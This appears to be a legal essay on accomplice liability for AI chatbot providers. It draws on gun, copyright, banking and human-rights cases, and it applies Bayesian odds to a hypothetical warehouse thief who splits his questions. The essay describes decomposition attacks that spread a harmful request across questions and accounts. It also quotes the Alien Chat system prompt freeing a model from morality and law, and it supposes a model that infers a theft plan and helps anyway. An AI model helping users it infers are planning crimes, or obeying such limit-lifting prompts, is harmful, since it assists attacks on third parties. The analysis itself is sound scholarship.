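Justice Kagan had little doubt that some gun shops sold to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reprints her reasons for thinking that the manufacturers had not participated in those sales. Aiding and abetting normally concerns a specific wrongful act, and Mexico had not identified any illegal sale that a particular company had assisted. A plaintiff can instead allege that a company assisted a whole pattern of sales, but the help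 must then be "pervasive, systemic, and culpable", a phrase the Court had used in *Taamneh*.

Mexico had not explained how the manufacturers, who did not deal with the shops directly, would know which ones were breaking the law. Government agencies only occasionally told the manufacturers where guns from Mexican crime scenes had been sold. Mexico was left alleging that the manufacturers knew some unidentified shops were breaking the law and could have done more to find out which. Kagan considered this much like the complaint against Twitter. She treated the lack of supervision as inaction, and pointed out that law-abiding Americans, including millions of Hispanic Americans, might also like the guns that Mexico complained about.

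Kagan added that even if the manufacturers had known which shops were breaking the law, it was "far from clear" that selling to them on the same terms as everyone else could ever amount to aiding and abetting. She contrasted this with *Direct Sales*, where the company had given its biggest morphine buyer special discounts. The remark suggests that she leans against liability for the gun seller who knows but does not care, a question she had left open in *Rosemond*. It does not settle that question, because Mexico had not plausibly alleged such knowledge.

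The publisher of a model's weights is much like the gun makers, since it releases a lawful product and has no dealings with most of the people who use it. The provider of a chatbot is closer to the shop, because it deals with the user directly. If the company knew of one user's plan, Kagan's reasoning about knowledge would not apply, because there would be no middlemen, and the company's lawyers would have to rely on her remark about equal terms.

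Mexico's underlying complaint was that the gun makers had been careless, and it needed to prove aiding and abetting only because a federal statute shields them. Justice Jackson, concurring, left open whether the same business practices might be aiding and abetting under another statute or the common law.

### Video recorders and file sharing

Copyright lawyers have long argued about general-purpose technology. If someone copies a song without permission, the copyright owner can sue them for infringement. The owner may prefer to sue whoever supplied the equipment, under a doctrine called contributory infringement.

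In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because viewers were using it to copy television programmes. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four, borrowing a rule from patent law that selling a product is not contributory infringement if the product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The recorder met this test because people could use it to watch a programme at a more convenient time. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), the law professor Tyler Ochoa recounts that the justices had first voted five to four against Sony, and that the children's television presenter Mr Rogers may have helped Sony win by testifying that he was happy for families to record his show.

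*Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios v. Grokster* (2005) concerned software that let users exchange files directly with one another. The software had lawful uses, but people mostly used it to share music and films illegally. The Court held that lawful uses did not protect a company that distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright". As evidence of that object, the Court noted that the distributors had tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that the courts had effectively shut down, and had not tried to develop filters. They also sold advertising, so their revenue rose with use of the software. The Court added that the lack of filters would not have been enough by itself.

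A manufacturer was therefore not liable if its product had real lawful uses, unless it encouraged the unlawful ones. Neither case involved a company that knew which of its customers were infringing and kept serving them. For that situation, lower courts had a 1971 test, quite close to section 876(b), under which anyone who knows of an infringement and "materially contributes" to it is liable.

### Cox and the 163,148 notices

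Cox Communications provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony, by then a record company, sued Cox together with other music companies. They had hired the firm MarkMonitor to look for illegal copying online and trace it to particular internet connections. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections to which it had traced such copying.

When Cox received infringement notices about a subscriber, it sent warnings, then suspended service, and after thirteen notices considered ending the subscription. It said these measures had stopped 98 per cent of the infringement identified. The music companies replied that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. They also produced messages in which employees showed they would rather keep the revenue than act on the notices.

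Stohr (2026) reports in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* that a federal jury found against Cox in 2019 and awarded $1 billion, or almost $100,000 for each of about 10,000 works. The appeals court set aside the award and rejected one of the two theories behind it, vicarious liability, which required Cox to have profited directly from the infringement. Subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. The court upheld the finding of contributory infringement, reasoning that Cox knew which accounts kept infringing, expected them to continue, and kept them connected for the money. An employee who lets the warehouse thief keep using a chatbot because he pays his subscription is in much the same position as Cox.

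In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (March 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that finding. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement or that the service was tailored to it. A provider induces infringement by actively encouraging it through specific acts, as the companies in *Grokster* did. A service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

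Cox had neither induced infringement nor tailored its service to it. It had discouraged infringement, however half-heartedly, and people use the internet for many lawful purposes. Thomas wrote that "mere knowledge that a service will be used to infringe" does not prove intent, and he traced the point to a 1911 case about an unauthorised film of *Ben-Hur*.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought that Thomas had needlessly ruled out every other basis for liability. She wrote that under his rule, an internet provider could sell a connection without liability to a man who says he needs it because another company cut him off for piracy. She would have applied the ordinary law of aiding and abetting.

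Her version of that law also requires intent, but knowledge can sometimes prove it. A person who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot someone with it, may be liable even if he does not want anyone to be shot. The American Law Institute notes that she took this example from the Restatements, including section 876(b). The knowledge has to be specific, though, and Cox's was not. Each notice identified a connection but not the person using it, so Cox could not tell which member of a household had copied the music, or whether a neighbour had borrowed the password. Some connections served universities or smaller internet companies with thousands of users. Sotomayor concluded that Cox was at most indifferent, which is not enough for liability.

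The two opinions would treat a chatbot provider very differently if its staff knew about a particular user. Sotomayor excused Cox because of a gap in its information. A chatbot provider often lacks that excuse, because it has the user's own words and an account that usually belongs to one person. Under Thomas's rule, the provider's knowledge of the user would make no difference.

### How far *Cox* reaches

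Thomas's reasoning depends heavily on copyright. He pointed out that the Copyright Act does not mention liability for another person's infringement, and he declined to extend what earlier judges had added to it. He took his two categories from patent law, which the Court has long regarded as closely related to copyright law. His reasoning does not apply easily to a claim that a company helped with a theft or a killing. Such a claim usually rests on judge-made common law, and section 876(b) expressly covers those who knowingly help.

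Lawyers will still try to extend *Cox*, and Ochoa expects them to start with trademark law. Since 1982, a supplier has been liable under trademark law if it continues to serve someone whom it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing. Apart from the words "reason to know", this is almost identical to the standard that *Cox* rejected. Ochoa sees good arguments for and against extending *Cox*, because trademark law has different origins from copyright but there is no obvious reason why the general rules about helpers should differ between statutory wrongs. He notes that one court has already distinguished *Cox*, on grounds he considers tenuous.

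The reasoning has attracted much criticism. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, write that the majority "mangles the ordinary meaning of 'intent'", although they warn critics against focusing on details and missing the larger picture. Ochoa objects that Thomas ignored the difference between a product and a service. Sony sold a video recorder and never dealt with the buyer again, so it could not know who would misuse it. A service provider has a continuing relationship with its customer and can end it once it learns of misuse. This objection seems right, and it applies more strongly to a chatbot, which gives new help with each prompt.

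Within copyright, *Cox* benefits AI companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) concludes that it will be harder to sue companies whose tools some people use to infringe, and gives users of generative AI as an example. The law firm Sterne Kessler thinks a company would be at risk mainly if it marketed its system as a way to reproduce copyrighted works, or designed it so that infringement was its main function. But the decision concerns liability for what users do. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* points out that it does not change direct liability, so a copyright owner can still argue that a company whose model produces a copy has itself infringed.

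If a court did apply Thomas's test to the warehouse theft, the company would probably win. "Tailored" in *Cox* describes the service as a whole, and a general-purpose chatbot has a great many lawful uses, even if it tailors an answer to a particular thief. The owner's lawyer could argue that each answer is a separate service, but that would stretch "tailored" far beyond its meaning for a product like the Betamax.

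The owner has a slightly stronger argument under inducement. Sotomayor's summary of *Grokster* lists "instructing how to engage in an infringing use" among the active steps that can make a supplier liable. A chatbot that explains how to empty a loading bay unseen gives instructions in the ordinary sense. But *Grokster* concerned companies whose managers wanted the infringement, and the chatbot's instructions do not show that anybody at the AI company wanted a theft.

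### Which statutes allow the claim at all

In June 2026 Cisco, another technology company, won a case about aiding and abetting, this time without any ruling on what it had known or wanted. Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government has suppressed since 1999, alleged that Cisco had built a surveillance system, Golden Shield, and that the authorities had used it to find, arrest and torture them.

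The allegations in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court decision, went well beyond indifference. As Sotomayor recounts them, Cisco's chief executive met Chinese leaders and expressed support for the project's aims. Internal files described Falun Gong members as "viruses", and marketing material advertised tailoring the system to the campaign against them. Engineers in California then supported and expanded the system for years. If the plaintiffs had proved all this, it would have been strong evidence of intent under almost any of the tests described so far.

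The Court did not consider that evidence, because Justice Amy Coney Barrett held that neither of the two federal statutes the plaintiffs relied on allowed the claim. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets federal courts hear certain cases about violations of international law, but six justices decided that judges may not use it to create new kinds of lawsuit. The Torture Victim Protection Act allows a suit against anyone who "subjects" another person to torture. Barrett read that word to cover people who cause torture, not those who help from one or more steps away, and thought Congress would have mentioned aiding and abetting if it had meant to include it. Sotomayor dissented on both statutes, while Kagan and Jackson dissented on the first but agreed with the result on the second.

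The justices therefore did not decide whether a helper must act with purpose or whether knowledge is enough. The appeals court had held in 2023 that knowledge was enough under international law, and the justices reversed it without discussing the point. *Cisco* does not establish that technology companies are liable only if they share their customers' aims.

After *Cisco*, a plaintiff should first check whether the statute he is using covers helpers at all. The terrorism statute in *Taamneh* expressly covers them. *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (Livshiz, Harkness and George, 2026) notes that a federal law on trafficking and forced labour also covers them, and that victims can still try state tort law or foreign law. The warehouse owner would be suing under state law, so *Cisco* would not bar his claim.

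### The Alien Chat prompts

A Shanghai case shows what evidence of tailoring can look like for a chatbot. Two developers ran Alien Chat, a companion app that used other companies' language models. According to ComplexDiscovery's *When AI Becomes Accomplice*, the app had 116,000 registered users by the time the developers were arrested in April 2024. About 24,000 users had paid a total of more than 3.63 million yuan (around $520,000) in membership fees.

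Investigators examined 12,495 chat segments from 150 paying users and classified 3,618 of them, or 29 per cent, as obscene under Chinese law. They also had the app's system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. One of these allowed explicit sexual content, and another stated that the model "can be unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law". In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court sentenced one developer to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months for producing and disseminating obscene material for profit.

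This was a criminal case in a country with much broader obscenity laws than America's, so it is no precedent for an American judge. The court also treated the developers as producers of the chatbot's output rather than as accessories, and nobody charged the users. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, objects that the developers were really helpers, and that it is odd to punish them when the people they helped face no consequences. The objection has some force if the developers only supplied a tool, but less if they decided what it would produce.

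The prompts distinguish the case from *Taamneh* and *Cox*. Twitter's algorithms handled ISIS content like any other content, and Cox did nothing to make copying easier. The developers of Alien Chat had written down, in plain language, what they wanted the model to do. An American court looking for inducement, or for a service designed around unlawful use, would find such instructions very useful, because a person wrote them, not the chatbot. A company that sold a chatbot with instructions to help users get past alarms and avoid guards would have a similar problem after a warehouse theft. For a general-purpose provider, the prompts are more likely to help the defence, since they may include instructions to refuse.

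On appeal, the developers argued that they had only wanted to make conversations livelier, and that the underlying models tended to produce explicit replies anyway. Their lawyers asked for experts to test whether the same prompts necessarily lead to pornographic content. The appeal court postponed its hearing to obtain technical opinions, and the case was still pending when ComplexDiscovery described it. The test is a sensible way to measure how much difference the prompts made. It is less relevant to intent, because someone who writes an instruction allowing explicit content presumably expects to get some, even if the model would have produced it without the instruction.

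## What a provider knows when a request is split into parts

Few companies will write instructions as revealing as Alien Chat's. If a provider has told its general-purpose chatbot to refuse criminals, a case against it will probably depend on what it knew about the user. When a user splits a request into parts, that knowledge is a matter of degree. Someone reading the warehouse thief's first question would learn almost nothing about him, but might start to worry by the fourth.

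### How far four questions raise the odds

The numbers in this example are invented to show the method. Suppose one user is planning a warehouse theft for every 100,000 who are not, so the odds that any given user is a planner are 1 to 100,000. Suppose also that a planner is ten times as likely as any other user to ask each of the four questions. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in response to evidence, each question then multiplies the odds by ten.

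After one question, the odds that the user is planning a robbery are 1 to 10,000. After all four, they are 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 per cent. This assumes the questions are independent, meaning that among both honest users and planners, those who ask one question are no more likely to ask the others. If the user also says he is going to rob the warehouse, and a planner is a thousand times more likely to say this than an honest user, the odds rise to 100 to 1.

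| What the provider has seen (invented figures) | Odds that the user is a planner | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 100,000 | 0.001% |
| One question | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Two questions | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Three questions | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| Four questions | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| Four questions and a stated intention | 100 to 1 | 99% |

On these figures, the four questions together are stronger evidence than the announcement, because they multiply the odds by 10,000. A user who announced a robbery and had asked nothing else would be planning one only about 1 per cent of the time, since novelists and people making jokes write such things too.

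The weakest assumption here is that the questions are independent. Someone opening a small wholesale business might need all four answers, so an honest user who asks one of the questions may be quite likely to ask the rest. If the second, third and fourth questions each multiply the odds by only three, the final odds are about 1 to 370, or 0.3 per cent. But if hardly any honest users ask all four within an hour, the combination is more suspicious than the separate questions suggest. To choose between these figures, a company would need data on what its honest users ask, which an employee reading a single conversation does not have.

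### Recklessness, belief and knowledge

Courts do not define mental states by percentages, so these figures match the legal standards only approximately. If the odds that a question about shift times comes from a thief are 1 to 10,000, the risk is too small to count as substantial, and the answer's usefulness to everyone else easily justifies taking it.

An employee who goes ahead despite a 9 per cent risk might be reckless, but only if he is conscious of the risk, so an employee who saw only the fourth question would not qualify. The risk must also be unjustifiable, which depends on what the user is asking for and what he might do with it. Refusing to explain van hire to ten honest people to inconvenience one thief does not seem worthwhile, but most people would find the same 9 per cent risk intolerable if the four questions pointed to a bombing. Even then, recklessness would not make the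 company an accomplice under the Model Penal Code, though it could matter if prosecutors charged the company with a crime of its own, as Indiana charged Ford.

New York's facilitation offence requires the helper to believe it "probable" that he is aiding someone who intends a crime, and 9 per cent falls well short of that. A fifth question of the same kind would raise the probability to 50 per cent, and a sixth to 91 per cent. An employee who understood the significance of all six could be guilty of facilitation if the other elements were present.

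If the employee is 99 per cent sure that the user is planning a theft, he knows it, at least under the Code's definition, which accepts awareness of a high probability. The plan is a present fact, but the theft is in the future, and if only a third of such planners go through with it, its probability is about 33 per cent. Under Judge Parker's view in *Backun*, knowing about the plan would be enough for liability once the crime took place. Section 45 of England's Serious Crime Act requires the employee to believe that the crime will be committed, and he might honestly think that this user would not go through with it.

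No probability establishes purpose. An employee could be 99 per cent sure of the theft and still hope that the thief gets caught.

### Separate conversations, accounts and companies

If the thief asks everything in one conversation, the chatbot has all four questions when it answers the last one. If he uses one account over several months, the provider still has the questions but must look back to connect them. The questions are also weaker evidence, because in that time an honest person may well change jobs, move house and sell old stock for unrelated reasons.

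If the thief spreads his questions across several accounts, each account may show only one question, which leaves the odds at 1 to 10,000. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) finds that providers can link requests across accounts only to a limited extent, and that stronger protection can block more honest users by mistake. If the thief takes each question to a different company, no company has reason to suspect him, and the ordinary rules of corporate attribution do not combine what unconnected companies know.

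American banking law has dealt with a similar problem. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. In the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer, James McDonough, made 31 withdrawals above that limit in just over a year. Each time, he handed one teller two to four cheques for less than $10,000 apiece and received the cash in a single bundle. The bank argued that the rules gave no fair warning that it had to report such withdrawals. The court disagreed, because each withdrawal involved a single visit and a single transfer of cash.

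The court distinguished McDonough's withdrawals from cases in which customers had used several banks and other courts had found no duty to report. It had held earlier, in *Anzalone*, that a bank committed no crime by failing to report a series of transactions when it did not know that the customer was structuring them to avoid a report.

Today's rule also depends on knowledge. Under eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it "has knowledge" that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in a business day. The rule counts a bank's domestic branches as one institution. The equivalent rule for casinos, in FindLaw's *§ 31.1021.313 Aggregation*, treats a casino as knowing what its employees know, including what they learn by examining machine-readable records. Read naturally, this wording does not cover records that no employee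 has examined.

On the same approach, an AI provider would know about the thief's four questions only once an employee had looked at them together. But questions are harder to assess together than withdrawals. Anyone can add two withdrawals of $6,000 and see that they exceed the limit, while two people could read the same four questions and disagree about whether they suggest a theft.

### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

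In the warehouse case, an executive or a human reviewer might learn of the plan, an automated filter might flag the conversation, or the model might infer the plan while composing its answer. These possibilities have quite different legal effects.

An executive's knowledge is the easiest to attribute to the company because it can satisfy even the Model Penal Code's rule on senior managers, but executives seldom read customers' conversations.

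Under federal law, a reviewer's knowledge can be enough to establish the company's knowledge. The trial judge in the Bank of New England case told the jury that the bank knew whatever any employee knew within the scope of his job. A former teller testified that a head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable but once chose not to report him because he was "a good customer". This resembles the case of the employee who lets the thief continue in order to keep him as a subscriber. AI companies sometimes have people examine individual accounts, as OpenAI did with the account of the person who later carried out the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

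The judge also instructed the jury on collective knowledge: if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this would allow the jury to convict it merely for poor internal communication. The First Circuit approved the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not be able to plead innocence because no single employee knew all of it.

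Suppose four reviewers at the AI company each read one of the thief's questions. Pooling what they have read puts the probability of a theft at only 9 per cent, so it does not give the company knowledge of a plan. A fifth reviewer reads only the announcement of the robbery. On the invented figures, she could reasonably put the chance that the thief means it at 1 per cent and move on. Pooling what all five have read raises that chance to 99 per cent, and the company would then know of a plan that none of its employees had recognised.

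The bank's objection is serious, because a company whose staff fail to share information seems careless rather than knowing. But the instruction mattered less to the outcome than it might appear, since there was evidence that Murphy herself fully understood the position. Pooled knowledge was also not enough to convict without proof of wilfulness, either in an employee or through "flagrant organizational indifference" to the reporting rules. The jury acquitted Murphy, another head teller and McDonough of the charges it considered against them, and convicted only the bank.

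The bank's crime was failing to file its own reports, not helping a customer commit a crime, so the decision doesn't establish that a company can become an accomplice through the combined knowledge of its employees. It is also unclear how combining employees' mental states could ever produce purpose. If none of five employees wants a theft to happen, the group doesn't want it either.

If an automated filter flags the conversation as suspicious and puts it in a queue that nobody opens, no employee knows about the thief. But somebody decided how sensitive the filter should be and who should read the queue. If managers knew that the flags were usually right and assigned nobody to read them, a plaintiff could use this as evidence of indifference. Monthly totals of flagged conversations would show that the managers knew about the problem in general, but not that they knew about this user.

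The model would make its inference while the company could still withhold the answer, which is when the inference is most useful. Suppose the model writes in its reasoning that the user probably wants to rob a warehouse, then answers him anyway. A human adviser who did this would know about the plan. But the collective knowledge instruction in Bank of New England covered what employees knew, and a model is not an employee. A court could extend the doctrine to software, though that decision does not.

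### Deliberately not looking

A company might try to avoid liability by making sure that none of its staff find out about wrongdoing. Courts respond with the doctrine of wilful blindness, which the US Supreme Court set out in the patent case *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011).

SEB, a French company, had patented a fryer that stayed cool on the outside. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one in Hong Kong without American patent markings and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, without telling him it was a copy. He did not find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began supplying the fryers to an American company.

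SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing its customers to infringe the patent, which requires knowledge of the infringement. The lower court had held that deliberately disregarding a known risk was enough. Justice Alito, writing for the Court, required that a defendant both believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Pentalpha lost even under this test, because Alito could see no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to deny knowledge later.

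The first requirement would rarely be met for a single chatbot user. People at the company usually can't believe that a particular user is probably a thief until one of them has read what he wrote, and even someone who had read all four questions should put the probability at only 9 per cent. The doctrine would fit better if a reviewer became suspicious after reading the announcement together with some of the questions, and a manager who shared her suspicion told her to close the file before she could confirm it.

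A company that deletes every conversation after thirty days is also taking a deliberate step, but if it suspects nobody in particular, it lacks the belief that willful blindness requires. If it has never built a system for connecting suspicious questions, it may not have taken a deliberate step to avoid knowledge. It could still be careless, but carelessness does not count as knowledge under *Global-Tech*. A company that looks less is therefore in some ways safer from liability, which is a problem for anyone designing a new standard.

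Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not stretch a statute to cover it. He questioned whether a lawyer who avoids finding out that his client is lying is as blameworthy as one who knowingly presents the lie, and suggested that it might depend on the lawyer's reasons. That matters for AI companies because protecting customers' privacy is a respectable reason for not reading their conversations. Reasons are not part of the majority's test, but they are likely to affect the result in practice. Alito inferred Pentalpha's guilt largely from its lack of an innocent explanation, and a privacy policy that predates any suspicion would be a fairly good explanation.

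### Some users and this user

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the AI company has ten million users. At odds of 1 to 100,000, about a hundred of them are planning warehouse thefts. The company can be practically certain that some of its users are planning thefts, even though the chance that any given user is doing so is only 0.001 per cent.

If all hundred planners ask all four questions, about a thousand honest users will too. An analyst who searched the records could list roughly 1,100 accounts and be confident that about a hundred belonged to thieves, without knowing which. This knowledge is much more specific than what Twitter or the gun makers had, but it is still not knowledge about any one account.

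The distinction matters because it affects what the helper can do. A shopkeeper can refuse a customer he knows to be a burglar, but if he knows only that some of his customers are burglars, he can be sure of refusing them all only by closing the shop.

Unlike the shopkeeper, an AI company could pay people to read the 1,100 conversations, or have its model withhold a few particularly dangerous answers from everyone. If these measures were cheap and would have prevented the theft, the warehouse owner could argue that the company was negligent not to take them.

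A company can also know that its own product is dangerous. Just Security discusses *People v. Knoller*, in which two large dogs killed a woman in the hallway of a California apartment building. Their owner, Marjorie Knoller, had ignored repeated warnings and roughly thirty incidents in which the dogs were out of control or threatened people and other dogs. She had therefore been told about the danger of these particular dogs, beyond the common knowledge that some dogs bite. The state's highest court held that the type of murder charged required awareness that her conduct endangered another person's life.

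For an AI company, the nearest equivalent would be test results showing that its model readily assembles criminal plans. These would not identify the next thief, so they would do little to show that the company was his accomplice. They could help show that the company itself was reckless or negligent. Knoller's case is an imperfect guide even on that point, because nobody chose to commit a crime between her conduct and the death.

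### Whether the model can have a state of mind

Even if the model infers the plan and helps anyway, nobody can sue or prosecute it as the knowing party. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency* that the law treats an AI system as property, with no rights or duties of its own. They quote a federal appeals court's 1984 remark that "robots cannot be sued".

Making the model a legal person would not solve the problem by itself. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that nonhuman legal persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders. The authorities can find, question, prosecute and replace these people. If a chatbot were a legal person without such an officeholder, there would be no useful way to punish it.

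A court could instead keep the company as the defendant and treat the missing state of mind differently. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) start from the view that current AI programs lack intentions in the human sense. They warn that if liability depends on intention, companies could escape it by replacing people with software. They propose that the law presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people and companies responsible for the program would have to meet an objective standard, usually reasonable care, even where a human actor would be liable only for recklessness, knowledge or purpose.

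In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a man accused of making online threats was at least reckless, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his messages as threats of violence. The Court reasoned that people might otherwise keep quiet for fear of misjudging the limit. Ayres and Balkin's main argument is that this reason for examining a defendant's actual thoughts does not apply to a program, because a program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence.

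This argument is persuasive for defamation and copyright, the two applications Ayres and Balkin work through. Complicity is a harder case because the defendant is a company or its employees, and a conviction would treat them as thieves or killers. Fear of conviction could lead the company or its employees to withhold useful answers, even if the model itself cannot be frightened. Ayres and Balkin acknowledge that listeners have an interest in receiving information, but note that the law does not normally excuse a speaker for that reason.

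The presumption of intent would also produce strange results if a court applied it directly to accomplices. If one in eleven users asking the same questions is a thief, a theft is foreseeable in the loose sense used in negligence cases. The court would then presume that the model intended to help the thief, even though it gave the same answer to ten honest users. Reasonable care is a more workable test here, but it would replace complicity with negligence, and the penalty should reflect that.

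Mukherjee and Chang look for evidence of human fault in how an AI system was built and how it behaved. They would treat the goals a company gave its system as evidence of intent, the risks the system predicted as evidence of foresight, and its safeguards as evidence of care. They call this approach "operational agency" and describe it as a legal fiction that lets a court examine the conduct of the people behind the system.

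In the warehouse case, the court would first examine what the company had trained its model to do. Training it specifically to help people defeat alarms would be strong evidence of purpose, but training it to be generally helpful would be very weak evidence. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that an instruction to maximise engagement "at all costs" might indicate recklessness or negligence.

The court would then look at logs and risk scores. If the company's filter rated the conversation as dangerous, the company could not easily claim that the harm was unforeseeable. This seems right for negligence, but the rating is much weaker evidence of actual knowledge, which aiding and abetting generally requires. Mukherjee and Chang cite the Bank of New England case to support their approach, but the court there combined the knowledge of human employees and did not have to consider software predictions.

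They go further and suggest that a developer who trains a model on text about known risks cannot later claim ignorance of them. This argument is too broad. A model trained on much of the internet has processed text about almost every known crime, so its developer would be treated as having foreseen all of them.

For safeguards, they use another of Learned Hand's ideas, a formula under which a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose the theft would cost the warehouse owner $55,000. If one in eleven users who ask all four questions is a thief, the expected loss is $5,000 per user. But if refusing the last answer would stop only one theft in a hundred, because the information is easy to find elsewhere, each refusal saves only $50 on average. Answering would then be careless only if a refusal cost the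 company and its users less than $50. These figures are invented too, but they show why a high risk score alone cannot establish whether the company took reasonable care.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) also rejects legal personhood as a solution. It proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. This is more flexible than a general presumption. A court could accept that a chatbot's answer was deliberate, in the sense that it was fitted to a goal, and still require proof of what a human knew before convicting the company as an accomplice.

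### What a company's own rules can prove

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, both publish rules on how their models should treat users who may be planning harm. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Under the first version, models were to assume the best intentions from users by default, according to the essay *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a post on the blog thezvi, lists later rules that models should not facilitate or encourage illicit behaviour and should try to prevent imminent real-world harm.

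These rules are compatible if the model gives a user the benefit of the doubt until he reveals a criminal purpose. OpenAI says this part of the Spec balances users' autonomy against precautions to avoid facilitating harm. The model should ordinarily answer the thief's question about vans, but not after he has announced the robbery.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) takes a similar view of stated intent. It says Claude should explain how to reset a bank account password, but not to someone who says he wants to get into his grandmother's account to steal her money. When the intent is unclear, Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best way to respond to all of them. Some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million would cause harm, while others deserve an answer even if most senders have bad motives.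 Unlike the legal definition of knowledge, this test depends on how severe the harm would be, so a theft and a bombing that are equally likely can lead to different answers.

Anthropic also treats harm that Claude causes directly as generally worse than harm that another person freely chooses to commit with its help. It generally holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does unasked. Explaining how to hire a van when asked would fall into the least serious category, because it is requested help with someone else's act. Telling the user, unasked, when the loading bay is unguarded would need more justification. Criminal law is often harsher on helpers than this ranking suggests, since an accomplice can receive the same punishment as the thief.

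A plaintiff might offer such rules as proof that the company knew about the danger. The Bank of New England case partly supports this. The bank's branch manual and an internal memo told staff to add up a customer's transactions. The First Circuit said that these documents did not themselves create a legal duty to report McDonough, but helped prove that the bank knew such withdrawals were reportable. The jury also had evidence that the tellers knew about McDonough himself. The Model Spec shows that OpenAI foresaw that some users would want help with crimes, but it is not evidence that anyone there knew about a particular thief.

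The rules mostly help the company on the question of purpose, because a business that wants its customers to commit crimes has little reason to train its model to refuse to help. They would hurt the company if internal messages showed that managers had relaxed them for profitable customers. OpenAI has also made public commitments about its intentions, including that it will optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. A plaintiff's lawyer could compare these commitments with the company's internal documents.

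A company's rule that its model failed to follow may also be evidence of negligence, since it suggests that the company thought the precaution worthwhile. But a company's rules can be stricter than the law. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* accepts that OpenAI may have good reasons to refuse to give shoplifting tips, such as its reputation, but objects to the pretence that the law requires it to refuse. If courts treated every departure from a published rule as unlawful, companies would have a reason to publish vaguer rules. And if the chatbot kept helping after the thief announced the robbery, a rule requiring it to stop would suggest that the company's safeguards had failed, not that the company wanted the theft.

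## Lawsuits and investigations over chatbots that answered attackers

Victims of two school shootings are suing OpenAI over the attackers' conversations with ChatGPT. The first shooting took place at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee in April 2025, and the second in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI read the Florida conversations before the attack. In the Canadian case, employees had reviewed the shooter's conversations eight months before the attack, and the company had closed her account.

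Many of the details come from complaints, which present the plaintiffs' side, and OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

### The questions before the Florida State shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded six. Prosecutors accuse Phoenix Ikner, a student there, of the shooting. Elizabeth Mall, a bystander hit by one of the bullets, alleges in *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) that Ikner used ChatGPT for months, including for homework, exercise routines and relationship advice.

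He also told it that he was lonely, depressed and had been bullied. He asked about suicide, extremist politics and earlier school shootings, including one at FSU in 2014. He uploaded photographs of guns and asked what they were and how they worked. He asked how deadly a school shooting had to be to attract national attention, and when the student union was busiest. On the day of the attack, according to Mall, he asked what would happen if there were a mass shooting at FSU and what would happen to the shooter. Shortly before the attack, he asked how to operate one of the guns.

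OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from many public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity" (Fortune, 2026).

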